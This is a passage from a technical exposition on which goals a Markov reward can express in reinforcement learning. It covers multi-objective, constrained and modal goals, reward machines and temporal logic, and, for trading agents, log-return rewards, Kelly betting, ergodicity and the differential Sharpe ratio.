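Abel and colleagues ran the test on randomly generated tasks in small random environments. The standard setting had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and two acceptable policies. They changed one feature at a time and drew 200 random tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the tasks. The share that a reward could express fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and fell sharply as those policies became less alike. The looser version of acceptability was easier to satisfy throughout. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they used.

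A small example suggests why the strict version is so demanding. With four states and three actions there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. Suppose every policy visits every state. If two optimal policies differ in two or more states, following one in some of those states and the other in the rest gives a third optimal policy. The only pairs that can be the sole optimal policies are therefore those that differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs, or one in ten. A single policy can always be expressed by penalising every departure from it.

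The one-in-ten figure comes from random tasks, which are not the tasks people usually want, so it doesn't show how often designers will run into trouble. The policies a designer would accept probably have more in common than two policies drawn at random. But a designer who would accept any of several policies may still, without realising it, have a goal that no reward on single steps can express.

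Abel and colleagues also trained an agent on a reward that the test had produced, using the grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Both acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire moved in a direction that could not lead into it and waited for a slip to carry it onwards. Over 50 runs, the agent learned one of these policies quickly. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison favours the constructed reward because that reward already contained much information about the right policy.

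### Several objectives and one number

Many goals combine several aims. A driverless taxi, for example, should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. A designer could write a separate reward for each aim and decide how to combine the three expected returns. Skalse and Abate (2024) asked in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* when a single Markov reward can replace such a combination.

A single reward can express a goal that combines the expected returns of several rewards R₁, R₂, … only if some weighted sum R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, with fixed weights, ranks all policies as the goal does. This is because expected return is linear in the discounted visits to states and actions. If the goal's ranking depends only on the separate returns, the single reward must give equal returns to any two policies that tie on all of them, and the only linear functions with this property are weighted sums.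 The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining the preferences of individuals into those of a group.

A worst-case goal, which ranks policies by the lowest of their expected returns on several objectives, is not a weighted sum of those returns. Suppose an agent makes one choice, between food worth 4 and water worth 4. Always choosing food gives expected returns of 4 for food and 0 for water, so it scores 0. Always choosing water also scores 0. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives 2 for each, so it scores 2 and ranks first. Under a single reward, the coin toss's expected return would be the average of the other two policies' expected returns, so it could not beat both.

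A reward on single steps also cannot express lexicographic goals, which put one aim strictly first and use the next only to break ties. Suppose the taxi puts safety first and speed second. A weight of 1,000 on safety would let a speed gain of 1 outweigh any safety loss smaller than 0.001. A larger weight lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. Some weight is large enough if the designer has only a finite list of policies to rank. But policies can choose actions at random, so their differences in safety can be arbitrarily small, and no single weight works for all of them.

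In some cases, however, the extra objectives make no difference. For example, if the return for water is lower than the return for food under every policy, the worst-case goal is to maximise the return for water.

These results support the objection by Vamplew and colleagues that a weighted sum cannot represent every trade-off. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals of this kind violate at least one of the axioms. The lexicographic goal violates continuity, because no chance of a faster journey, however much faster, makes up for even the smallest loss of safety. That is a good reason to doubt the goal. Every journey carries some risk, so a taxi that put safety strictly first would never leave the airport. A designer who says "safety first" probably means that safety has a very large weight.

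Biological drives such as hunger and thirst are a harder case, because they often work as limits. Someone who has drunk enough gains nothing from another glass, and no amount of water makes up for a lack of food. A single reward can capture both facts if the state records how hungry and thirsty the agent is now, as in the grid world of Singh and colleagues, though a weighted sum of total food and total water would miss them. A Markov reward can be any function of the current levels, and the limit proved by Skalse and Abate applies instead to goals that combine separate expected returns.

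### Limits on an average

Many engineering goals are constrained, meaning that the designer maximises one expected total while keeping another above a limit. Csaba Szepesvári argued in 2020 that such goals challenge the Reward Hypothesis, because in general they do not reduce to a single reward. Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show which axioms constrained goals violate.

An agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time. Suppose the totals are deliveries made and the change in a battery's charge.

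| History | Deliveries | Change in charge |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | +1 |

The goal is to maximize the average number of deliveries without losing battery charge on average. Any lottery that meets this battery limit ranks above any that doesn't. An even chance of RL or RR gives 0.5 deliveries and no change in charge on average, so it ranks above LL, which gives one delivery but loses charge.

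Mixing each of these equally with RR turns the even chance into a 25% chance of RL and a 75% chance of RR, with 0.25 deliveries and a gain of 0.5 in charge. LL becomes an even chance of LL or RR, with 0.5 deliveries and no change in charge. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one containing LL makes more deliveries, so the ranking reverses, although independence requires it to stay the same.

Continuity fails too. An even chance of LR or RR meets the limit with no deliveries, so it ranks below the even chance of RL or RR but above LL. There should be some gamble between the best and worst of these that is exactly as good as the middle one. But any chance of LL, however small, pushes the average charge below zero, and the gamble drops to the bottom. (The authors' own continuity example treats RR as breaking the limit, which conflicts with their table.)

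No weight on battery charge makes the reward rank the mixture the designer wants above all alternatives. Suppose one unit of charge counts as much as w deliveries. If w is below 0.5, the best histories are LL and RL, which break the limit. If w is above 0.5, the best is RR, which makes no deliveries. At exactly 0.5, LL, RL and RR tie, so the reward doesn't distinguish the mixture she wants from LL alone.

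The problem arises because the limit applies to an average over runs, so a run that drains the battery is acceptable if enough other runs charge it. If the designer wants every run to meet the limit, she can assign a utility to each history and make it very low for any history that breaks the limit. That goal satisfies the first four axioms, and the agent only needs a record of the charge. In this example, the agent would choose RR every time.

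### Goals about what is possible

Skalse and Abate describe another class of goals, which they call modal. An ordinary reward depends on what happens in a run, while a modal goal also depends on what could have happened. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can satisfy without ever going back.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to avoid rooms it cannot leave. In a building where the storeroom door locks behind anyone who enters, the designer can penalise the agent for entering the storeroom. In another building with the same rooms, the cellar door locks instead, so the same reward penalises the wrong room. To express the general goal of avoiding rooms the agent cannot leave, the reward would have to depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

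Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal goal and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the goal does. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the goal does not really depend on the transition probabilities.

Abel and colleagues had found a related problem with an ordinary task. A robot moves between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and should press red in room 1 and blue in room 2. In one building, red keeps the robot where it is and blue moves it to the other room, so the correct policy takes the robot to room 1 and keeps it there. In a second building the buttons do the opposite, so the correct policy takes it to room 2. If the reward depends only on the room, room 1 must earn more in the first building and room 2 in the second, so no single reward works in both. A reward for pressing the right button would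 solve this case but not the modal one, because Skalse and Abate's theorem also covers rewards that depend on actions.

How much this matters depends on what the designer knows. If she has a complete map of the environment, she can list every state from which the agent cannot return, and the Reward Hypothesis holds. But people often use reinforcement learning because they don't have such a map. Skalse and Abate also point out that modal instructions may be safer when training happens in a simulator. An agent that avoids only the states that are unsafe in the simulation may go too near a danger that is worse in reality than in the simulation. An agent that avoids any state from which it could quickly reach danger has some margin for error.

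### Adding memory to the state

State augmentation, which adds a record of relevant history to what the agent observes, fixes many of these failures. The cleaning robot only has to remember its last action. The designer can then give it a reward of 1 whenever its next action is different. The robot earns the maximum reward by alternating between cleaning the kitchen and recharging in the hall, as the designer wants, whichever it does first.

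This is the same fix as recording whether an agent has rested on the path. Bowling and colleagues note that the record can be the state of a small machine that tracks the past.

Whether the repair contradicts Abel and colleagues depends on who chooses the state. They assume that Alice, the designer, receives an environment with fixed states, and they ask which tasks a reward can express there. If she may add to the state, a reward can express the task. In practice, an engineer can usually add a variable, but she has to notice that one is missing.

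Remembering past steps makes the learning problem larger. A robot that must visit ten rooms in any order needs to remember which ones it has visited, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. It has to learn what to do in each room for each record it encounters.

Even with perfect memory, a reward on single steps cannot express some goals. The limit on average battery charge applies across many runs, so recording everything in one run does not help. In general, memory can repair a violation of the fifth axiom but not of the first four, which apply to whole histories. Skalse and Abate have a separate theorem on risk-averse goals, which belong with other objectives that are not sums of rewards.

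### Reward machines and temporal logic

Memory is easier to manage if the designer can describe exactly what the agent needs to remember. A reward machine does this with a finite set of machine states and rules for moving between them. For the goal "visit the kitchen, then the garage", three machine states are enough:

- Nothing done yet. Entering the kitchen moves the machine to the next state, and entering the garage changes nothing.
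- Kitchen visited. Entering the garage gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to the last state.
- Finished. There are no more rewards.

The same step into the garage earns 0 or 1 depending on the machine's state. If the agent can observe that state along with its location, the reward is Markov again. The machine therefore describes a compact form of state augmentation, which stores only whether the robot has visited the kitchen. Because a reward machine has finite memory, it cannot check whether a robot has visited the garage exactly as often as the kitchen when runs can be arbitrarily long. The difference between the counts can grow without limit.

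Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that a formula can describe the order of events. The kitchen and garage goal becomes "eventually (kitchen and eventually garage)". A run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, and policies are ranked by their probability of satisfying it.

A logical formula is convenient for stating a task but gives no credit for coming close to satisfying it. Take the formula "always not in the fire". A robot with a 1% chance of entering the fire each day and a robot with a 50% chance are both certain to enter it eventually. Both therefore satisfy the formula with probability zero and rank equally. A discounted penalty for entering the fire would rank the robot with the 1% chance higher.

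A designer can train an ordinary agent on a formula by translating the formula into extra states. Some formulas add only a constant number of states, while others multiply the number by a factor that grows exponentially with the formula's length. Linear temporal logic also cannot express the modal goals, because it describes only what happens in a run. A related language, computation tree logic, can express many of them by referring to the different ways a run could continue.

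### Rewards with several components

Another repair is to give the agent several separate reward numbers at each step. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) treats a policy as acceptable if each of its expected returns meets a threshold, and proves that these vector rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from some degenerate cases.

Thresholds help in the cleaning robot example. Each time the robot cleans, it receives 1 on one reward component and −1 on another. A policy passes if, over one visit to each room and ignoring the discount, it totals at least 1 on the first component and at least −1 on the second. Cleaning in both rooms fails on the second component, and recharging in both fails on the first. The two acceptable policies pass, but so does tossing a coin in each room, because the robot then cleans once on average. Half the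 time, it will clean in both rooms or in neither. Miura's result concerns deterministic policies, so it does not exclude this random one.

The designer must also say how the components combine, and standard algorithms, which maximise a single expected return, may no longer apply. Researchers have still written algorithms that can learn both lexicographic and constrained goals. Skalse and Abate sketch a more general method for goals given by a smooth function of the expected returns. It calculates how a small change to the policy would affect each return, and from this how the function's value would change, then adjusts the policy to increase that value.

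### Comparing the alternatives

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. The policies can choose actions at random but can depend only on the current state. The table lists some of the alternatives.

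| Way of stating the goal | Score that ranks policies |
|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted return |
| Limit average reward | Long-run average reward per step |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted return, with rewards that depend on the machine's state |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a run satisfies the formula |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted return, adjusted for how randomly the policy acts |
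| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | A chosen function of the expected discounted return |

The last of these can handle the cleaning robot without any memory. The designer gives a reward of 1 for cleaning and ranks policies by how close their expected total reward is to 1, again ignoring the discount. As with the thresholds, the robot that tosses coins also gets the top score.

Subramani and colleagues prove that each of the table's five alternatives to a Markov reward can express some task that the other four cannot, so none of them is a general replacement. The most expressive method is to rank the policies directly, but they suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise the most expressive formalisms in general. They advise designers to learn several formalisms and choose one to suit the task.

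The choice also matters when a program learns the reward from people's judgements. In many such systems, the learned reward assigns a number to each single step, so it is Markov by construction. If the people care about the order of events or a limit on an average, the program can only approximate what they want. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse the resulting behaviour could be.

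## Log returns as the reward: growth instead of expected wealth

In trading, wealth multiplies from one step to the next, while a reinforcement learning agent adds up its rewards. So although trading looks like an easy case for the Reward Hypothesis because money is already a number, a designer who wants an agent to grow a portfolio has to turn products into sums. Designers usually do this by rewarding the log return, which also determines how much risk the agent takes.

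### Simple and log returns

Let Wₜ be the investor's wealth after step t. The simple portfolio return xₜ is the gain as a share of the wealth before it, and the log return is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two wealths:

xₜ = (Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁) / Wₜ₋₁

log return = ln(Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁) = ln(1 + xₜ)

Simple and log returns are almost equal for small changes but differ a lot for large ones. A gain of 1% is a log return of 0.995%. Suppose instead that a portfolio gains 50% and then loses 40%. The simple returns add up to +10%, but wealth has gone from 100 to 150 to 90. The log returns are about 0.405 and −0.511, and they add up to exactly ln(90/100), or about −0.105.

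The match is exact because the intermediate wealths cancel:

ln(W₁/W₀) + ln(W₂/W₁) + … + ln(W_T/W_T₋₁) = ln(W_T) − ln(W₀)

Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, use this identity to justify log returns as the reward for a stock-picking agent, because the compound portfolio return is not a sum. The log-return reward is also an instance of the earlier conversion from utilities to rewards, with log wealth as the utility.

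The designer could instead reward the change in dollars, which adds up to the total gain. But a 1% rise then earns more reward when the agent is richer, so the state has to include wealth. Simple returns avoid that, but their sum ignores compounding. If u(h) is the gain per dollar from a history h, then a step with simple return x followed by h gives x + (1 + x)u(h), whereas a plain sum gives x + u(h). The multiplier 1 + x is above 1 after a profitable step, which Temporal γ-Indifference does not allow. Log returns add across steps, so their multiplier is always 1.

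In a portfolio of several assets, the assets' returns have to be combined before taking the logarithm. If half the money is in a stock that rises 50% and half is in cash, the portfolio gains 25%, a log return of 0.223. Averaging the two assets' log returns would give 0.203. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Filos, 2018) computes the whole portfolio's simple return, subtracts trading costs and then takes the logarithm.

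### The effect of a discount factor

Filos also discounts the log returns, as most reinforcement learning algorithms do, and then the intermediate wealths no longer cancel. With a discount factor γ, the sum over T steps is

γᵀ⁻¹ ln(W_T) + (1 − γ)[ln(W₁) + γ ln(W₂) + … + γᵀ⁻² ln(W_T₋₁)] − ln(W₀)

The weights on W₁ to W_T add up to 1, so the agent maximises a weighted average of log wealth over the run, with more weight on the early steps. Over 250 trading days with γ at 0.99, final wealth has a weight of only 8%. The discounted total can also have the wrong sign. With γ at 0.5, a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 40% scores 0.405 − 0.255 = 0.15, although the investor has lost a tenth of her money.

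Discounting makes no difference to the best choice when each choice affects only the next portfolio return, as in a series of separate bets. It matters when the agent pays now for a later gain. Suppose a trade costs 1% of wealth today and adds 0.15% on each of the next ten days. Without discounting, the gains total 1.5% and the trade is worth making. With γ at 0.9, they count for only about 0.9%, so the agent declines the trade.

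### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

A simple bet shows how much the choice of reward can change behaviour. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and each round a bettor can stake any share f of her wealth on heads at even money. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave people $25 and half an hour to bet on such a coin, and paid them whatever they had at the end.

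Staking a fraction f of its wealth multiplies an agent's expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f each round, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, its expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2, times what it started with. But the chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 times its starting wealth is only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Otherwise it ends with nothing, because a single loss wipes it out.

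An agent that maximises expected log wealth looks for the highest value of

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The slope of g is zero when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. *At What Frequency Should the Kelly Bettor Bet?* (2018) gives the best stake as 2p − 1 for an even-money bet won with probability p. At a stake of 20%, g is 0.0201, so wealth grows about 2% a round.

| Stake | Expected wealth after ten rounds | Median wealth after ten rounds | Long-run growth per round |
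|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | −0.2% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | Ruin |

Expected wealth keeps rising down the table, while median wealth peaks at a stake of 20%. A bettor who stakes 40% has the odds in her favour on every toss and still slowly loses money. After a win and a loss she has 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 of what she had, and three wins to every two losses don't quite make up for this.

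The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything makes the expected log return minus infinity, however good the odds. This violates the continuity axiom, which rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Log wealth is a proper utility only when some money is always left, so the designer has to cap the stake a little below 100% or put a floor under wealth.

### Whether log returns ignore risk

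Filos writes that a log-return reward "focuses only on the profit" and takes no account of variance, so he expects it to produce highly volatile agents. A short approximation shows that the first part is wrong. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Taking averages turns the last term into half the average squared portfolio return. Over a day or a week the mean is tiny compared with the spread, so the average square is nearly the variance, and

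mean log return ≈ mean simple return − ½ × variance

If two strategies both gain 0.04% a day on average, but one has a standard deviation of 1% and the other 2%, their mean log returns are about 0.035% and 0.02%. The less volatile strategy therefore earns more reward, despite the equal average gains.

Filos's expectation of volatile agents is more reasonable, because the deduction is always half the variance and many investors would want it to be larger. In 1969 the economist Robert Merton derived a rule for how much to invest in a risky asset, which the wealth manager Elm Wealth (2017) writes as

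share of wealth to invest = (μ − r) / (nσ²)

Here μ is the asset's expected return, r is the risk-free rate, σ is the standard deviation of the asset's return and n is the investor's risk aversion. Maximising log wealth corresponds to n = 1. If the asset is expected to return 5 percentage points more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20%, the log investor puts 125% of her wealth into it, borrowing the extra 25%. With n = 3 she would invest 42%.

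A log-return reward has no n to adjust. Multiplying it by 10 scales the mean and the deduction equally, so the best policy stays the same. A designer who wants more caution can add a separate risk-sensitivity term, as *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (Hanetho, 2023) does, or train on log returns and then scale down the positions. According to the approximation, half the best stake keeps three quarters of the growth, and twice the best stake reduces growth to about zero. The coin roughly fits this pattern, with growth of 1.5% at a stake of 10% and −0.2% at 40%.

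### The dispute over log wealth as a goal

The rule of staking 20% on the coin comes from John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire while he can still bet at the original odds. He proved that, at fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the wire carries information. A tip on an even chance that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits, so the gambler's money doubles about every 34 bets.

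Kelly said his use of the logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. Logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. It follows that, with probability one, the gambler will eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead. Kelly added that this reasoning fails if the game stops after a set number of bets, since the right stake then depends on how the gambler compares being broke with being rich. It also fails if the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, in which case he should maximise expected money.

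The economist Paul Samuelson objected that log wealth is one preference among many. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, Samuelson (2011) attacks the belief that a long series of bets makes maximizing expected log wealth right, or nearly right, for everyone. He did not dispute Kelly's theorem, and in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson (2011) concedes that a bettor who maximizes expected log wealth will almost certainly beat someone who bets according to "my own tastes for risk".

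These positions are compatible because finishing ahead almost every time is different from having the higher expected utility. Suppose someone's utility is −1/W, which falls faster than the logarithm as wealth W approaches zero. Her best stake on the coin is about 10%, however many rounds she plays. Over a long game, the bettor who stakes 20% will very probably end up richer than she does. But in the rare runs with many losses he ends up much poorer, and under her utility function those runs outweigh the rest.

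Bad runs remain possible even after many bets. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation by Ziemba and a colleague of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. They ran it 1,000 times, starting each run with a wealth of 1,000.

| | Kelly stakes | Half the Kelly stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
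| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Runs that ended above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

After 700 favourable bets, 13% of the Kelly runs had made no money, and the worst had lost 98%. Ziemba defends the Kelly rule for many uses but accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He says this criticism is partly why most finance academics do not recommend the rule.

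### The argument from ergodicity

The physicist Ole Peters argues that the logarithm follows from how wealth changes over time, without any assumption about preferences. A process is ergodic if the average across many parallel runs equals the average over one long run. Compounding wealth is not ergodic. If a huge number of people each staked 40% of their wealth on the coin in every round for 100 rounds, their average wealth would be about 2,200 times the starting amount, but the median bettor would have lost 22%. Log returns in this game are ergodic, so their expected value is also a single bettor's long-run growth rate.

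Peters applied this in 2011 to the St Petersburg paradox, a game with infinite expected winnings that few people would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli had explained their reluctance in the eighteenth century by supposing that people value the logarithm of wealth. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters derives a mathematically equivalent formula but interprets it as a growth rate. He objects that utility is arbitrary and that people can therefore use it to justify reckless bets.

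Some evidence suggests that people do respond to how their wealth changes. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which participants' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and roughly linear utility when gambles added to it. Peters would predict this shift, and a fixed taste for risk would not explain it. But the result describes how people choose, so it does not answer Samuelson's objection, which was about how they ought to choose.

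Critics of the theory have published objections, and Peters and several colleagues replied to one critique in 2023. The main difficulty seems to be the one Samuelson raised, that the growth rate describes a single run only in the limit of infinite time. After 100 rounds at the Kelly stake, a bettor still has an 18% chance of being behind. The theory also implies that two people who face the same bets should choose the same stake, so it has to treat Merton's n as 1 for everyone. This seems too strong, because a retired teacher who bets less than the Kelly stake is not making a mistake by giving up some growth for safety.

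An agent can maximize the expected value of wealth, log wealth or −1/W and still satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, provided that wealth stays between two positive limits. Log returns are a good choice if the agent reinvests its gains over a long period and the designer cares about the typical run. Otherwise, using them commits her to a preference she may not hold.

### Transforming rewards in other tasks

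Peters and several reinforcement learning researchers have tried to apply the same idea more generally. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a fair coin that pays 50% of the stake on heads and takes 40% of it on tails. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 5% a round but shrinks a typical bettor's wealth by about 5%. Staking 25% of wealth gives the fastest growth, 0.6% a round.

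They trained two agents for 100,000 episodes using the standard settings of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. One agent's reward was the change in wealth, and the other's was the log return. They then ran each policy 100 times, for 1,000 rounds each time, from a starting wealth of 100.

| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
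| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Log return | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The first agent had learned to raise expected wealth, which is what it was rewarded for, but 100 runs were too few to include its rare enormous wins. When Baumann and colleagues ran its policy a million times, the mean was about 48,000. The second agent fell short of its target, since a constant stake of 25% would have a median of about 50,000. Results varied between training runs, and some agents trained on transformed rewards learned never to bet.

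The logarithm suits this game because wealth changes by an amount proportional to its current level. In most tasks the designer doesn't know how the total evolves, so Baumann and colleagues estimate a transformation h from a recorded run. They measure how the typical size of a change, s(u), depends on the running total u, and then set

h(x) = ∫ du / s(u)

This stretches the scale where changes are small and compresses it where they are large, so changes in h have about the same spread everywhere. If s(u) is proportional to u, the integral is the logarithm. The reward for each step is the change in h, so the rewards again add up to the difference between h at the end and h at the start. With a transformation estimated this way, the PPO agent reached a median of 17,517 on the coin game.

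The evidence from other tasks is more limited. Baumann and colleagues tried the method on two standard simulations and tested the policies' robustness by changing the simulated hardware after training. In one, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the transformation helped slightly when they doubled the pole's length. In the other, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and only the agent trained on transformed rewards still succeeded after they lengthened one link. Each comparison used five runs. Neither task involves compounding, so it is unclear whether better long-run growth explains the results.

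*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), a later tutorial, extends the argument to an agent that can be destroyed. A delivery robot averages about 89 points a trip if it goes through a crowd, with a 1% chance of destruction each time, and 80 points if it goes round. Going through the crowd every time eventually destroys the robot. However, this example does not require a new objective, because a destroyed robot earns nothing afterwards and the ordinary expected total therefore already favours the safe route for a robot due to make 23 trips or more. In the coin game, by contrast, expected wealth favours staking everything however long the game lasts.

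The tutorial describes two other methods. The first estimates the growth rate from a sliding window of recent steps and combines it with the usual objective, using a weight that gives the designer some of the control a plain log return lacks. So far, this method handles only a limited set of actions. The second keeps the reward unchanged and has the agent face the same bet many times within one episode, carrying its wealth forward. Over a long episode, enormous wins are so rare that the agent hardly ever sees one, and it learns from typical outcomes. The agent is still maximising expected wealth, so this method appears to work only because training samples too few runs to find the enormous wins.

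All three methods have worked only in simple environments. Baumann and colleagues note that in harder ones the right transformation may depend on the agent's state and actions as well as the running total. They also leave open how to combine the theory with a discount factor, which most of the algorithms they want to improve use.

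## Risk-adjusted ratios as the reward: the differential Sharpe ratio

Under a log-return reward, volatility counts against a strategy at a fixed rate of half the variance. Many fund managers work to a different standard, the ratio of gain to risk. William Sharpe proposed the best-known version in 1966 for evaluating mutual funds:

Sharpe ratio = average portfolio return / standard deviation of portfolio returns

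The usual definition subtracts the risk-free rate from each portfolio return. If that rate is set to zero for simplicity, a portfolio that gains 0.1% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1. Analysts often multiply this by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, to get an annual figure of about 1.6.

The Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on the size of the stake. On the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, staking a share f of wealth gives an average gain of 0.2f and a standard deviation of 0.98f, so the ratio is 0.204 for every f. An agent that maximises the ratio has no reason to prefer a stake of 20% to one of 100%, even though a single loss at 100% would take all its wealth. The ratio can help an agent choose what to hold, but the designer has to limit the size of the stake in some other way.

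### Why one step has no Sharpe ratio

Log returns add up to the growth of the whole run, but the Sharpe ratio of a run can't be found by adding or averaging the ratios of its parts. Suppose a fund gains 1%, 2% and 3% in its first three months and 5%, 6% and 7% in the next three. The ratios for the two quarters are 2.4 and 7.3. The ratio for all six months is 1.9, lower than either, because the jump between the quarters adds to the spread. A single month has no spread, so its ratio is undefined.

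The effect of one month's return on the ratio also depends on the other months' returns. After gains of 1%, 2% and 3%, a gain of 4% lowers the ratio from 2.45 to 2.24. After returns of −4%, 0% and 4%, the same gain raises it from 0 to 0.30. No reward that depends only on the latest portfolio return can reproduce this difference. The designer could give the agent the whole ratio at the end of the run, but the agent would learn slowly, like the one that had to walk five cells to find its reward.

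### Deriving a reward for each step

John Moody and three colleagues proposed a way round this in *Performance functions and reinforcement learning for trading systems and portfolios* (1998). Their differential Sharpe ratio rewards each step by roughly the amount that it changes a running Sharpe ratio. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, summarise the method, which needs only two running averages. A is the average portfolio return so far, and B is the average squared portfolio return. A new portfolio return R updates them as follows:

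new A = A + ηΔA, where ΔA = R − A

new B = B + ηΔB, where ΔB = R² − B

The adaptation rate η (eta) is a small number that sets how far each new result moves the averages. The variance is B − A², so the running Sharpe ratio is S = A/(B − A²)^(1/2). If η were zero, S would not change. For a small η, the new ratio is approximately S + ηD, where D is the rate at which S changes as η rises from zero. Raising η moves A at the rate ΔA and B at the rate ΔB, so by calculus

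D = ΔA/(B − A²)^(1/2) − A(ΔB − 2AΔA)/(2(B − A²)^(3/2))

Over a common denominator, the terms containing A²ΔA cancel and leave the differential Sharpe ratio:

D = (BΔA − ½AΔB)/(B − A²)^(3/2)

The fund with an average daily gain of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1% has A = 0.001 and B = 0.000101. For a gain of 2%, ΔA is 0.019, ΔB is 0.000299 and the reward is 1.77. For a loss of 2%, the reward is −2.27. If η is 1/252, the gain raises the running ratio from 0.100 to 0.107.

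The minus sign in the numerator is easy to miscopy, and with a plus sign the agent would learn to gamble. A bet that gains or loses 2% with equal probability adds risk for no expected profit. Its average reward is −0.25, compared with −0.05 for a day in cash. With a plus sign, the bet would average about +0.05 and cash would get −0.15. Saffell (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, confirms that the second term should lower the reward when the squared portfolio return is above its running average.

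### Large gains and losing records

Saffell also points out that D is highest when R = B/A. For this fund, the reward peaks at 5.05 for a gain of 10.1%. A gain of 20% earns 0.15, less than the 0.91 for a gain of 1%, and anything above about 20.2% earns a negative reward. If one of the agent's holdings were about to raise the fund's value by 20% in a day, the agent would get a higher reward by giving away half the profit.

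An agent trained on this reward therefore has a reason to sell winners early and avoid investments with rare but huge payoffs, such as shares in a small company awaiting drug trial results. The effect is slight for a broad stock index with a daily standard deviation of 1%, which almost never gains 10% in a day. But the reward peaks at a smaller gain when past returns are steadier. After the monthly gains of 1%, 2% and 3%, it peaks at 2.3%, which is why a gain of 4% lowered the ratio.

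Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, consider an analyst who always knows which half of the firms in an industry will do better over the coming year, buys those and bets against the rest. Among American utilities from 1981 to 1999, she would have made an average of 49% a year and never had a losing year. Her Sharpe ratio would have been only 2.5, because the ratio counts variation among her gains as risk.

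A losing record has the opposite effect. When A is negative, the second term in the numerator changes sign, so volatility raises the reward. If A is −0.001 and B is unchanged, the bet on gaining or losing 2% earns an average reward of +0.25, while cash earns 0.05. The bet earns more because a wider spread of returns brings a negative ratio closer to zero.

Goetzmann and colleagues find the same incentive for a human manager. If the manager's average return is negative partway through an evaluation period, the best plan is to borrow as much as possible so that later results outweigh the earlier ones. Suppose 40% of the period has passed and the manager's strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 for the rest of it. With extreme borrowing, the ratio for the whole period approaches 0.43, however bad the start was.

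### Counting only losses as risk

One repair is to replace the standard deviation with the downside deviation, which ignores the spread among gains. Saffell uses the downside deviation ratio:

downside deviation ratio = average portfolio return / DD

DD = √(average of min(R, 0)²)

Every gain counts as zero in the average under the root. The same expansion in η gives a reward for each step, which Liu and Yang also use for their stock-picking agent:

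D = (R − ½A)/DD if R is positive

D = (DD²(R − ½A) − ½AR²)/DD³ otherwise

The table compares the two rewards for a fund with A = 0.001, B = 0.000101 and a downside deviation of 0.7%. The rewards are on different scales, so only the pattern within each column matters.

| Portfolio return | Differential Sharpe ratio | Differential downside deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | −15.2 | −28.9 |
| −2% | −2.3 | −3.5 |
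| 0% | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| 2% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10.1% | 5.1 | 14.4 |
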